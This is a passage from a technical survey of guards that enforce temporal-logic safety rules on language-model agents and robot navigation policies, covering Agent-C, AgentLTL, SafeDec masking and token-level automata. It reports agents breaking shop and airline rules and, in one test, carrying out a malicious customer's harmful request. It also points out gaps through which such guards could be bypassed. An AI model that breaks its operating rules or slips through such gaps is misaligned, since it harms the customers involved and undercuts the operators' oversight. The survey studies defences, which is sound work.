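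Kamath and colleagues could use only re-prompting for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, because these models' full token probabilities are not available. Without a guard, each model broke a rule in 7% to 8% of the shop tasks and about 30% of the airline tasks. Agent-C removed these violations and raised utility by 1.5 to 4.8 points in all four combinations of model and domain. The gains are small because these models already completed most of what they could within the rules. In a separate set of 17 shop tasks with a malicious customer, Sonnet carried out the harmful request in 29% of runs without a guard and in none with Agent-C.

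As with Safety Chip, the policies that the program enforces also define what counts as a violation, so the perfect scores are weak evidence that the rules are right. The refund policy, for example, allows a refund to the original payment method or to a gift card that the customer already has. The formula tests only whether the payment method's name contains "gift_card", so a refund to another customer's gift card would pass unless the refund tool makes its own check.

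The rule about asking for confirmation has a similar weakness. Before the agent changes an order, it must call a tool that records the customer's approval. The solver can verify that the agent made this call, but not that the customer agreed.

Agent-C also slows tasks down. Qwen3-32B took an average of 480 seconds per ordinary task with Agent-C, compared with 333 without a guard, 409 with AgentSpec and 494 with DynaGuard. The relative delay is greater for smaller models. Qwen3-8B took 331 seconds for a shop task with Agent-C and 149 without.

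In the shop, the guard added 142 to 182 seconds for each of the three model sizes. This suggests much of the delay comes from the solver and other work outside the model, although a guarded agent may also make more calls because it gets further with the task. Kamath and colleagues give no run times for the re-prompting mode on the open models, so the experiment with both modes compares their token use but not their speed.

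### AgentLTL: gating finished calls and training on the rules

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses one set of rules both to block calls and to train a model. Its rule language adds "for every" and "there is" to LTL, with variables that stand for values from the trace. A rule can require, for example, that an agent process every number an earlier call returned.

The program tests each finished call before executing it. It blocks the call if executing it would make a rule impossible to satisfy. It leaves "eventually" requirements until the end. Because it tests each rule separately, it would not detect that opening the system log leaves an agent with two incompatible duties.

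Elkoussy and Perez tested two responses to a violation. In "block and warn", the program blocks the call and sends a warning, but if the model's next call is identical, the program treats it as a deliberate decision and executes it. "Soft block" has no such exception, and the program ends the run if the model keeps violating the same rule.

They ran seven models on procedures with up to 50 calls to simple arithmetic tools. Each rule has a weight, and the score is the total weight of the satisfied rules divided by the total weight of all rules. The Agent-C study instead used the share of runs that obey every rule.

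| Model | No enforcement | Block and warn | Soft block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block and warn raised the average from 0.76 to 0.85, but the two models that started with the highest scores got slightly worse. Soft block, the stricter response, lowered the average to 0.75. A run that ends early can't make the calls that the rules still require, so ending it to stop one violation can cause several others. Elkoussy and Perez also warn that stopping in the middle of a transaction may leave a real system in an inconsistent state. For example, an agent might cancel an old booking and be stopped before it makes the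 new one.

Elkoussy and Perez used the score as part of the reward for training Qwen3-4B, a model half the size of the one in the Agent-C experiment. They trained it on 300 short examples. On the full benchmark, its score for following the rules rose from 0.56 to 0.78, its share of correct answers rose from 13% to 57%, and the number of calls it needed per task fell from 51 to 9. On two kinds of procedure that they had kept out of the training data, the score rose from 0.63 to 0.80 and the share of correct answers from 8% to 46%.

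Without enforcement, the trained model scored about as well as the average of the seven much larger models, but it had practised on simplified versions of many of the same procedures. Only half of its reward came from the rules. The rest came from correct answers and similarity to a reference solution, so the experiment doesn't show how well the model would have scored if trained with the rules alone.

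## SafeDec: masking the movements of navigation robots

SafeDec applies masking to robots that don't write out a plan. These robots are controlled by trained policies, neural networks that take in camera images and an instruction such as "find an alarm clock" and output movement commands one at a time. Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues first described the method in *Constrained Decoding for Robotics Foundation Models* (2025) and presented a later version, *SafeDec*, at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

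These policies are transformers, like language models, and compute a logit for every command in a short fixed list. Each command is a single token, so the program can mask whole actions. Applying the rules is difficult because they describe places and the commands describe movements.

### Simulating each command before choosing it

Unlike a written action such as "go to the ward", the command "move forward" doesn't name a room. Whether it breaks a rule against entering the kitchen depends on where the robot is and which way it faces. The program therefore needs a model of motion to predict where each command would take the robot.

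SafeDec uses a simple one, the unicycle model, which treats the robot as a point with a position $(x, y)$ and a heading $\theta$. A command that moves the robot by a distance $d$ and turns it by an angle $\omega$ leads to

$$x' = x + d\cos\theta, \qquad y' = y + d\sin\theta, \qquad \theta' = \theta + \omega$$

The policies that Kapoor and colleagues tested can move the robot 0.2 metres forward or back, or turn it on the spot by 30 or 6 degrees in either direction (Yüksel and Aksaray, 2026, *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models*).

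Let $f$ be the motion model, $s$ the current state of the robot and $z_i$ the policy's logit for command $a_i$. The hard mask simulates every command one step ahead and changes the logits as follows:

$$z'_i = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } f(s, a_i) \text{ violates the rule} \\ z_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, the softmax function then gives the forbidden commands a probability of zero and rescales the rest. SELP tests only the action that the model proposes, but SafeDec's check is fast enough to run on the whole list, taking about 0.00001 seconds per step according to Kapoor and colleagues.

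One step of simulation is enough for rules of the form "always stay out of this region", because the robot breaks such a rule the moment it enters and the simulated robot has no momentum. Turning on the spot never changes its position, so a robot in a permitted place always has at least two permitted commands, and the mask can't become empty. A heavier robot that needs several steps to brake could become unable to avoid the region before a one-step check detected a problem.

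### Measuring how close the robot is to breaking a rule

SafeDec's rules are formulas of signal temporal logic (STL). STL has the same "always", "eventually" and "until" operators as LTL, optionally with time limits, but its basic statements are inequalities between numbers, such as "the robot's $x$ coordinate is less than 3". We can therefore calculate how far a rule is from being broken as well as whether it is broken. This number, called the robustness, is positive if the rule holds and negative if it doesn't.

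The robustness of a single inequality is the margin by which it holds. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" changes the sign. "Always" takes the smallest value over time, and "eventually" takes the largest.

Suppose a robot must stay out of a square that extends from 3 to 4 metres in the $x$ direction and from 1 to 2 metres in the $y$ direction. The robot is outside if it is beyond at least one of the four sides, so the robustness of a position is

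$$r = \max(3 - x,\; x - 4,\; 1 - y,\; y - 2)$$

If the robot is at (2.9, 1.5) and facing the square, a step forward takes it to (3.1, 1.5), where the robustness is −0.1. Turning leaves the robustness at 0.1, and moving back raises it to 0.3.

The soft mask adds a bonus to each logit that depends on this score:

$$\tilde z_i = z_i + \beta\, e^{\alpha r_i}$$

Here $r_i$ is the robustness of the position that command $a_i$ leads to, $\beta$ sets the weight of the rule relative to the task, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the bonus rises with the score. The table compares the two masks for a policy with three commands, whose logits are 3, 1 and −1, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 10$.

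| Command | Robustness | Original probability (%) | With hard mask (%) | With soft mask (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move forward | −0.1 | 86.7 | 0 | 28.0 |
| Turn | 0.1 | 11.7 | 88.1 | 28.1 |
| Move back | 0.3 | 1.6 | 11.9 | 43.9 |

The soft mask still lets the robot enter the square more than a quarter of the time. It also reverses the ranking of the two permitted commands, making the retreat more likely than the turn, whereas the hard mask preserves the ratio of their probabilities.

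Kapoor and colleagues defend the soft mask by pointing out that the motion model is only approximate. A command predicted to end just inside a forbidden region might end just outside it, and the policy may need that command to reach its target. If an error has already carried the robot into the region, every small movement ends in a violation. A hard mask may then block every command, while the robustness scores still show which direction leads out.

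However, the bonus grows exponentially with distance, so it has the most influence when the robot is far from danger. With the same settings and the square 3 metres ahead, the bonus for moving back would be about 81 larger than the bonus for moving forward, far more than any ordinary difference between logits. An implementation needs a cap on the score or a much smaller $\alpha$.

### Tests in simulated homes

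Kapoor and colleagues tested SafeDec in AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished homes, with program-generated layouts. They used three existing policies. SPOC learned by imitating shortest paths, PoliFormer by reinforcement learning, and Flare by imitation followed by reinforcement learning. Each result is an average over 200 episodes.

Of the four rules in the conference version, two keep the robot in or out of regions of the floor:

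- Avoidance: the robot must never enter any of several randomly placed squares, each one square metre in area.
- Geofence: the robot must always remain inside a randomly chosen subset of the rooms.

The comparison includes a filter that checks each command after the policy has chosen it and replaces any that would break the rule with a left or right turn on the spot. In each table cell, the first figure is the percentage of runs that obeyed the rule, and the second is the percentage that completed the task.

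| Rule and policy | Policy alone | Filter | Hard mask | Soft mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance, SPOC | 72.0 / 82.5 | 100 / 72.0 | 100 / 72.5 | 93.0 / 76.0 |
| Avoidance, Flare | 75.5 / 82.0 | 100 / 78.5 | 100 / 81.0 | 83.0 / 82.5 |
| Avoidance, PoliFormer | 77.0 / 82.5 | 100 / 75.5 | 100 / 78.5 | 87.5 / 83.5 |
| Geofence, SPOC | 78.0 / 81.5 | 100 / 72.0 | 100 / 76.5 | 95.5 / 80.0 |
| Geofence, Flare | 68.0 / 81.0 | 100 / 66.5 | 100 / 67.5 | 80.0 / 71.5 |
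| Geofence, PoliFormer | 73.0 / 81.5 | 100 / 67.5 | 100 / 72.5 | 85.5 / 77.5 |

The perfect scores of the filter and the hard mask follow from their design, as long as the motion model is right. The hard mask had higher task success than the filter with every policy and every rule, by 0.5 to 5 points. Kapoor and colleagues reported a gain of 0.5 to 3 points on their conference poster, but it reaches 5 for PoliFormer under the geofence.

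None of these gains is convincing on its own. A success rate near 75% over 200 episodes has a standard error of about 3 points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 4 if the runs are independent. The better evidence is that all the differences are in the same direction, although they are not fully separate tests because the same three policies appear under each rule.

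### Masking or just a poor substitute?

Kapoor and colleagues' ideal is the policy's distribution over whole runs, restricted to those that obey the rule. They argue that changing an action after the policy has chosen it distorts that distribution. Their filter does distort it, because it turns the robot on the spot even if the policy gave turning almost no probability and backing away a much higher one.

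But this is a fault of the fixed substitute, and other kinds of post-hoc rejection don't have it. Resampling, for example, gives a single command the same probabilities as the hard mask, as in the SELP example with landmark A. The experiment therefore shows that letting the policy choose the replacement is better than fixing one in advance, but it doesn't test masking against resampling.

Kapoor and colleagues also argue that the policy bases each command on the ones before, so when a filter overrides a command, the policy's internal record no longer matches what the robot did. A filter could avoid most of this mismatch by replacing the rejected command in the policy's history with the executed one.

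### What the mask costs

The hard mask lowers task success by 1 to 13.5 points compared with the unmasked policies, but those policies also get credit for tasks they completed by driving through a forbidden square. Under a geofence, the nearest alarm clock may even be in a room the robot is not allowed to enter.

A fairer measure is the share of runs that both obeyed the rule and completed the task. With the hard mask, this share equals the success rate, because no run broke the rule. For the policies alone, it can't be higher than the share of runs that obeyed the rule. Under the avoidance rule, for example, SPOC alone can reach at most 72.0%, while SPOC with the hard mask reaches 72.5%. The hard mask exceeds this upper limit for all three policies under the avoidance rule, and is at most 1.5 points below it under the geofence. So the mask lowers the share of tasks completed safely little,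 if at all, and may well raise it.

By the same measure, the soft mask may be worse than the hard mask. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that it strikes a better balance, and its task success rate is 1.5 to 5 percentage points higher, but it also breaks the rule in 4.5% to 20% of runs. If violations are as common in successful runs as in failed ones, the soft mask produces fewer safe successes in all six rows, although the two masks are practically equal for SPOC under the geofence. The soft mask would produce more safe successes only if most of its violations occurred in failed runs.

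No single value of the strength $\beta$ suits every policy. With PoliFormer, raising it to 10 improved both obedience and task success, but raising it further improved obedience and lowered success. With Flare, every increase improved obedience and lowered success.

### Errors in the motion model

Kapoor and colleagues tested how much depends on the motion model by adding random errors to the robot's movements, on the order of 1 centimetre and 1 degree per step (5% of a forward step and 3.3% of a large turn). Under the hard mask, the share of runs that obeyed the rule fell from 100% to 95.5–97.0%, depending on the policy. Under the soft mask, it fell from 83.0–93.0% to 81.0–88.0%.

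For all three policies, a hard mask with a slightly wrong model was still safer than a soft mask with a correct one. A safety margin would probably prevent most of the remaining violations. If the program required a robustness of at least 4 centimetres instead of zero, an error of 1 centimetre in the final step could not take the robot across the boundary, provided the program measured the robot's position again at each step. However, the robot could no longer use gaps that are only just wide enough.

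Measuring the robot's position is a separate problem outside a simulator. The policy needs only camera images, but the mask also needs the locations of the robot and the forbidden regions. Kapoor and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the need for roboticists to write the rules. They suggest that a learned model could eventually replace the unicycle equations.

### Adding SafeDec to a policy trained for safety

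A policy can also be trained to act safely. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes one such method, SafeVLA, which maximises task reward while keeping a measure of unsafe behaviour, such as collisions, within a set limit. Training builds the safety rules into the policy, so a user can't add a new rule without retraining.

SafeDec can be combined with safety training. On their poster, Kapoor and colleagues report that it considerably lowered the safety cost of two policies that had already been trained for safety.

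In *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, a second group (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this can reduce the number of completed tasks. They built a decoder modelled on SafeDec's soft mask and tested it on SafeVLA policies for three household tasks. Unlike the original, their decoder considers only the policy's most likely commands (12 in these tests) and always takes the one with the highest combined score. The table shows the results for the policies trained for safety.

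| Task | Safety cost, policy alone | Safety cost, with decoder | Success, policy alone (%) | Success, with decoder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 0.400 | 0.256 | 92.5 | 85.0 |
| Find an object | 1.120 | 0.255 | 85.0 | 81.5 |
| Fetch an object | 3.465 | 1.744 | 57.0 | 36.6 |

Success at finding an object fell by only 3.5 points. For fetching, which combines the search with grasping, the decoder reduced the policy's successes by more than a third.

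The safety cost is also lower partly because the robot gives up sooner with the decoder. Runs were shorter on average in every setting, which left less time to hit anything. In one task, where the robot had to find an apple, the policy alone kept driving into the same obstacle and failed with a safety cost of 23. With the decoder, the robot also failed to find the apple, but the run ended near the obstacle with a safety cost of 3.

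Nguyen and colleagues call the underlying problem a safe dead end, meaning a command that passes the check for the next step but leaves the policy with no chance of completing the task safely. It differs from a dead state in an automaton because it depends on what this policy would do next, and another controller might still be able to complete the task safely.

Their own decoder, VICS-G, intervenes less. It keeps the policy's choice unless that choice repeats a command that just failed or caused a collision, or triggers one of a few other alarms. In those cases, it ranks the alternatives, using recent failures to roughly predict which ones would make no progress. In the apple task, it replaced some of the forward moves with turns and steps back, and the robot reached the apple with a safety cost of 11. Over all six settings, which also include policies without the safety training, VICS-G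 lowered the safety cost by 1.9% to 57.5%, and success never fell by more than 2.5 points. The SafeDec-style decoder lowered the safety cost by 36% to 88%, but success fell by 3.5 to 20.3 points.

### Rules with a deadline

Checking one step ahead can't enforce a rule such as "reach a charger within 60 steps". Driving away from the charger doesn't break the rule immediately, and once the deadline passes it is too late to prevent the violation. Yüksel and Aksaray extend the mask to such rules by simulating the rest of the run.

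Their program has a backup policy, trained in advance only to satisfy the rule. For each command on the list, it simulates the robot carrying out that command and then following the backup policy until the deadline. If the resulting run satisfies the rule, the command stays available; otherwise the program sets its probability to zero. The robot can thus keep looking for an alarm clock as long as it could still reach the charger in time. If the motion model is exact and the backup policy can satisfy the rule from the starting position, the robot is certain to satisfy the rule.

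This test is stricter than the test for dead states, because the program keeps a command only if the backup policy itself can complete the run. That makes the guarantee easier to compute but forbids commands that a better backup policy could have recovered from.

Yüksel and Aksaray tested the method on the same three policies. The robot had to find a laptop, and the rule required it to visit three regions within 180 steps and stay out of two others. The policies had no information about the rule, and no run satisfied it without the mask, but all 200 runs in each configuration did with the mask. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the robot also found the laptop, for backup policies trained with two different methods.

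| | SPOC | PoliFormer | Flare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 81.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Mask with first backup policy | 71.5 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| Mask with second backup policy | 59.0 | 85.0 | 95.5 |

The backup policy matters a lot for SPOC and little for Flare. Yüksel and Aksaray suggest that the second backup policy could recover from fewer situations, so the mask removed more commands. They also point out that SPOC, which learned only to imitate good routes, copes worst when pushed off them. A similar weakness might explain why SPOC lost the most under SafeDec's avoidance rule, although it lost the least under the geofence.

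The method needs a map of the building and of the regions in the rule. If an error in the motion model leaves the robot with no permitted command, a backup policy takes control. Each new rule needs a new backup policy, so the method loses some of the flexibility that makes SafeDec attractive.

### Choosing among sampled movements

All of these decoders need the policy's probability for each command, but many robot arms run on policies that have no list of commands. A diffusion policy, for example, refines random numbers in stages into a short sequence of continuous movements, called an action chunk, so it has no logits to mask. In *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime*, Zoellner, Manganaris and colleagues (2026) instead draw several chunks from the policy and pick the one that best advances an automaton.

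At each decision, their program does the following:

1. The policy proposes a number of action chunks. In the navigation tests there were 32, each eight movements long.
2. For each chunk, a second network predicts what will change next, such as "the drawer is open" or "the light is on". It learned this from the same demonstrations as the policy.
3. The program looks up which automaton state each predicted outcome would lead to, and scores the chunk by how close these states are to acceptance.
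4. The robot carries out the chunk with the highest score, and the program updates the automaton with what actually happened.

If $d(q)$ is the smallest number of transitions from state $q$ to an accepting state, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1, the score of chunk $A$ is

$$U(A) = \sum_{q} P(q \mid A)\, \gamma^{d(q)}$$

Dead states are worth zero. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the robot has to open a drawer and then turn on a light. A state in which it has done neither is worth $0.9^2 = 0.81$, and a state with only the drawer open is worth 0.9. A chunk that has an 80% chance of opening the drawer and otherwise leaves the automaton's state unchanged scores 0.882. A similar chunk with a 10% chance scores 0.819. If the first chunk broke a rule the other 20% of the time, its score would drop to 0.72 and the robot would choose the second.

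The program thus weighs the risk of a violation against progress but does not rule violations out. If all 32 chunks are bad, the robot carries out the least bad one. Zoellner and colleagues acknowledge that their controller looks only one change ahead and provides no guarantees.

They use a learned prediction because robustness often doesn't help with objects. A position can be 10 centimetres or 3 metres from a forbidden square, but a light is either on or off. If the robustness is 1 for on and −1 for off, a hand that just misses the switch gets the same score as one moving away from it.

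Their experiments support this. In a simple navigation task, the policy had learned only to drive to one of four coloured regions at a time. The new method carried out three long instructions, including one to keep visiting all four regions, without an error in 50 runs of each. A program that ranked chunks from the same policy by robustness failed every time, even though distance is informative in this task. The best of the other methods succeeded in 12% to 60% of runs.

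In CALVIN, a simulated desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a button and a switch, the method completed an average of 94.3% of runs on six combined instructions. Zoellner and colleagues also ran it on a real robot arm that poured from a box into two bowls. The arm alternated between the bowls correctly in all five trials, although none of its demonstrations had shown this as a repeating task.

Robustness is still useful for enforcing limits on how the arm moves. When Zoellner and colleagues added rules about a forbidden region, the angle of the hand and the opening of the gripper, the method both obeyed the rules and completed the task in only 14% of runs. They then had the program use a learned model of motion to adjust each chosen chunk in small steps that increased robustness, and the figure rose to 92.7%.

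## Turning a rule about actions into a mask over tokens

SafeDec can mask whole actions because each command is a single token. A planner that writes "go to the ward" needs several tokens per action, so a mask has to permit or block a token before it is clear which action the model is writing. SELP and Agent-C avoid this problem by testing an action only after the model has finished writing it. The alternative is to translate the safety automaton, which reads actions, into one that reads tokens.

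### Two wards with similar names

Suppose the hospital has two wards, ward_1 and ward_12, and the contamination rule protects only the first:

$$G(\text{store} \rightarrow G\,\neg\text{ward\_1})$$

The model ends each action with a semicolon, as in "go to ward_12;". After a visit to the store room, the program must block "go to ward_1;" and allow "go to ward_12;".

Suppose also that "ward_1" is a token. The program can't mask it yet, because the model may write "2" next, which would name the permitted room, ward_12. If the model wrote a semicolon instead, it would complete the forbidden action. Some tokens also cross the boundary of a name or an action. The token "2;" finishes both the name and the action, and ";go to " ends one action and begins another.

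The same thing happens in other formal text. *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (Koo, Liu and He, 2024) gives the example of a function call in which one token contains a variable name, an equals sign and an opening quotation mark. *GRID* (Arjmandi, 2026) describes a company database where an analyst may read the tables "employees", "employees_public" and "orders" but not "salaries". After the model has written "emplo", the mask permits "yees" and "y" but blocks "yer", because no permitted name begins with "employer". At the start of a table name, it blocks "sal".

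Waiting for the next token can change the robot's destination. If the model generated "ward_1" as the complete name of the destination, the mask forces it to add the "2", and the robot goes to ward_12. A developer can prevent this by making each action's label a single token, as in SafeDec.

### Composing the rule with the vocabulary

Koo and colleagues solve the alignment problem with a finite-state transducer, an automaton that produces output as it reads. Their transducer turns tokens back into characters, using one central state with a loop for every token in the vocabulary. For example, the loop for "ward_1" reads that token and outputs its six characters.

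The safety automaton must then read characters too. The program replaces each action transition with a chain of transitions that spells the action's text, and merges chains that begin the same way. Feeding the transducer's output into this character automaton is called composition, and it produces an automaton that reads tokens. If $\delta$ is the transition function for characters and the token $v$ consists of the characters $c_1 \dots c_n$, the new transition function is

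$$\delta'(q, v) = \delta(\dots\delta(\delta(q, c_1), c_2)\dots, c_n)$$

If any character in a token has no transition from the state reached so far, the token has no transition either, and the program masks it. Tokens that cross a boundary between actions need no special treatment, because their characters lead from one action into the next.

Take a vocabulary of ten text tokens: "go to ", "store", "ward", "ward_1", "_1", "_12", "2", ";", "2;" and ";go to ". After a visit to the store room, the composed automaton permits the following:

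| Current action so far | Permitted tokens |
|---|---|
| Nothing | "go to ", end of plan |
| "go to " | "store", "ward", "ward_1" |
| "go to ward" | "_1", "_12" |
| "go to ward_1" | "2", "2;" |
| "go to ward_12" | ";", ";go to " |
| "go to store" | ";", ";go to " |

Before the robot visits the store room, only the fourth row differs. It also contains ";" and ";go to ", because the robot may still enter ward_1.

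The table permits several ways of writing the same room, such as "ward" followed by "_12", or "ward_1" followed by "2". A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, normally produces only one of these, so the model has seen little of the others in training. Cognetta and Okazaki (2025), in *Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction*, show how to build an automaton that accepts only the usual version. If the tokenizer always splits ward_12 into "ward" and "_12", this automaton can mask "ward_1" immediately, which also prevents the unwanted trip to ward_12. The disadvantage is that the automaton of usual tokenizations is large. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it took up 4.5 gigabytes, or 450 megabytes compressed.

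### The algorithm

The whole procedure has six steps:

1. Compile the formula into a deterministic automaton that reads actions.
2. Find the dead states by searching backwards from the accepting states, and delete them along with all transitions into them.
3. Spell out the remaining actions in characters.
4. Compose the result with the transducer for the model's vocabulary, and remove dead states again.
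5. For each remaining state, store the permitted tokens and the state that each one leads to. Permit the end-of-plan marker only in accepting states.
6. At each step of writing, look up the current state, set the logits of all other tokens to $-\infty$, let the model choose, and move to the stored next state.

The first five steps happen before the model starts. The transducer depends only on the vocabulary and the character automaton only on the rule, so a developer can reuse the transducer with other rules and the automaton with other vocabularies. Cognetta and Okazaki prove that composition takes polynomial time in the size of the two machines, and that if the character automaton is already minimal and deterministic, the result needs no further computationally intensive step to make it deterministic.

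Removing dead states before spelling out the actions prevents the model from starting an action name it can't finish. Suppose the rule forbids both wards. If the program checked only complete names, the model could write "go to w" and have no permitted way to continue. After step 2, no path begins with "go to w", so the mask prevents the model from writing it.

The second removal covers names that no sequence of tokens can complete. Arjmandi found one in a test database, a column called "Official_ratings_(millions)". The name was on the permitted list, but the grammar did not allow parentheses in column names. Every prefix of the name passed the check, and within 100 generations the model reached a point where the mask was empty. GRID now checks all names against the grammar in advance.

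Storing a full mask for every state can use a lot of memory. With one bit per token, a mask for Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens takes 16 kilobytes. SELP's drone automata average 354 states. If spelling out the actions adds 100 positions to each state, the masks take up about 570 megabytes. Storing a list of the permitted tokens instead takes much less memory, since few tokens can continue a room name. The program can also share one table among all states that permit the same actions.

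An output length limit can still cut a plan off before it reaches an accepting state. GRID handles this by tracking how many tokens the shortest valid ending would take. When the remaining budget gets close to that number, the program writes the ending itself, which for a robot plan would be a form of correction.

### How large the automaton can get

Only the first step has a severe worst case, because the size of the deterministic automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. *On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic* (2022) notes that a nondeterministic automaton, which can have several possible next states for the same input, grows only exponentially, but it is awkward to run.

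Part of the growth comes from rules that pick out a position counted from the end of a plan. Suppose the tenth-from-last action must be a washroom visit. A nondeterministic automaton needs only eleven states, because at any washroom visit it can guess that exactly nine actions will follow. A deterministic automaton can't guess, so it has to track which of the last ten actions were washroom visits, which takes $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ states. *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* identifies the ability to pick out such positions as one of two causes of the double exponential growth in its own construction.

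Restricting users to safety rules does not remove the double exponential worst case. *How Deterministic are Good-For-Games Automata?* (2017) points out that the classic example behind this bound is both a safety rule and a co-safe one.

In practice, the automata are usually much smaller. *LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2020) reports that the exponential gap between nondeterministic and deterministic automata often disappears once a program minimises the deterministic one by merging all states with the same future. *Hybrid Compositional Reasoning for Reactive Synthesis from Finite-Horizon Specifications* (2019) cites a finding that minimal deterministic automata tended to be orders of magnitude smaller than the nondeterministic ones that existing tools produced. In *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026), the current tool Spot failed to build the individual automata within 300 seconds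 for 30 of 1,145 benchmark problems. These problems come from a competition for synthesis programs and are probably harder than most rules for robots.

If the automaton is still too large, the program can build just the states the plan reaches. *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2026) describes a method called formula progression, which rewrites the formula after each action into what the rest of the plan must satisfy. After the robot enters the store room, for example, the contamination rule reduces to "never enter ward_1". But building the mask also requires knowing which states are dead, and the backward search in step 2 needs the whole automaton. If the program builds only part of it, it must search forward from each new state for a way to finish, so some of the computation again happens while the robot waits.

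### How fast the masks are

Koo and colleagues reported in 2024 that their system compiled a constraint in at most a few milliseconds and then took a few microseconds per token to apply it. Outlines, the main earlier system, took seconds or tens of seconds to compile a constraint. Newer engines mostly handle context-free grammars, which can describe nested structures such as program code but are harder to enforce than a finite automaton over room names.

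Two studies from 2026 measured several of these engines with the Qwen2.5 vocabulary of about 151,000 tokens. Arjmandi used a small SQL grammar. In *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, Yongmin Li, Yihong Dong and colleagues tested their own engine, PSC, on a different SQL grammar and 1,000 JSON formats. All times are in microseconds per mask.

| Engine | Arjmandi, SQL: median | Arjmandi, SQL: 99th percentile | Li, SQL: average | Li, JSON: average |
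|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRID | 6.7 | 15,906 | – | – |
| PSC | – | – | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| LLGuidance | 14.9 | 1,200 | 865 | 72 |
| XGrammar | 589 | 31,775 | 299,969 | 29,470 |

Each study's own engine is the fastest in that study by typical speed, and the figures for XGrammar differ by a factor of about 500 between the two SQL tests. The XGrammar gap arises partly because one figure is a median and the other is an average, which a few very slow masks can dominate, and partly because the grammars differ. The ranking is therefore less reliable than the order of magnitude for the fastest engines.

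A model takes much longer than that to compute its logits. In *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026), one run of a small model took between 8 and 19 milliseconds, so a mask that takes 15 microseconds adds less than 0.2%. The program can avoid this delay by computing the mask while the model is running, as *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) explains. The slowest masks are a bigger concern. One GRID mask in a hundred takes about as long as a run of the model, because the program has not reached that state before and has to search the vocabulary.

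PSC avoids such delays by doing more work in advance. It needs about half a minute to prepare a JSON format for Qwen2.5, but 80 minutes and 254 gigabytes of memory for SQL. That much preparation is reasonable for a programming language that stays the same for years, but not for rules that a user writes for one job.

Complete systems show a small to moderate slowdown. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a JSON constraint slowed vLLM, a widely used program for running models, by a factor of only 1.05 to 1.27, although the paper had predicted that it would at least halve vLLM's output. Arjmandi measured 1.5% more time per token with 32 simultaneous requests. None of these studies enforced a temporal rule, but once a safety automaton has been composed with the vocabulary, each step is the same kind of lookup. SELP's mask roughly doubled its trained model's planning time. A precomputed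 mask would probably avoid most of that delay, because the model would never have to resample a rejected action.

Constraints can also save time. If the mask permits only one continuation, the program can write it without running the model. In a robot plan, for example, every action must start with "go to ". *Breaking the Space Barrier* wrote forced text this way on six JSON tasks and needed 226 runs of the model instead of 343. But the program has to choose how to split the forced text into tokens, and *Grammar-as-a-Drafter* (2026) notes that this choice changes the probabilities of what the model writes next.

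The way a developer writes the grammar can also affect speed. Alpay and Senturk (2026) prove in *Attention Meets Reachability* that two grammars for the same language always give the same mask, but the work needed to compute it can differ. A developer could define a plan as "an action followed by a plan" or as "a plan followed by a plan". An engine that tracks every way to parse the text does a constant amount of work per token for the first kind of definition, but for the second, the work per token grows with the square of the text's length. A minimal deterministic automaton doesn't have this problem, because there is only one for each language.

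### When an observation comes between actions

So far, the text alone has determined the automaton's state. This works if the model writes the whole plan before the robot moves. But suppose that the robot must never enter a ward after it has found a spill:

$$G(\text{spill} \rightarrow G\,\neg\text{ward})$$

The text "go to the store room" contains no information about whether the room has a spill. The program has to stop the model at the end of the action, let the robot carry it out, read the sensors and only then move the automaton to its next state. The same applies to a software agent whose rules depend on what a tool returns.

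The stored tables remain valid, because the observation only determines which state the program looks up next. But the mask must now block every token that runs past the end of an action. With the token ";go to ", the model would begin its next action before the robot had reported on the last one. The test for dead states must also cover every possible observation, as it does in SafeTap's synthesis program.

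The mask is harder to build when an observation changes the list of actions itself. The robot's map may gain a room, or a database may return order numbers that are new to the program, which must then pause generation to build part of the mask. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* calls a grammar that changes with the input "input-dependent". In one of its tasks, the model must decide which person or thing a name refers to, and the grammar lists only the candidates for that name instead of all 470,000 entries in the catalogue.

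*XGrammar-2* (Linzhang Li, Yixin Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an engine designed for agents whose tools change from one request to the next. In a test of 100 requests, each with 100 tools drawn at random from a pool of 1,908, no two requests had the same complete grammar, but the engine could reuse about 80% of the parts. In a separate test with realistic tool calls, it compiled a grammar in about 10 milliseconds, compared with more than 1,000 for the original XGrammar. A 10-millisecond delay between actions hardly matters for a robot that takes a minute to cross a building. With the constraints on, the complete system ran within 6% of its unconstrained speed.

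XGrammar-2 also lets the model write freely between calls, so that it can reason before it acts. The engine scans for a tag that opens a call to a listed tool and applies the grammar from there on. According to Linzhang Li and colleagues, the engine accepts anything that does not match a listed tag as ordinary text. If a developer blocks a tool only by leaving it off the list, the model could still write a call to it, so the program that executes calls must ignore calls to unlisted tools.

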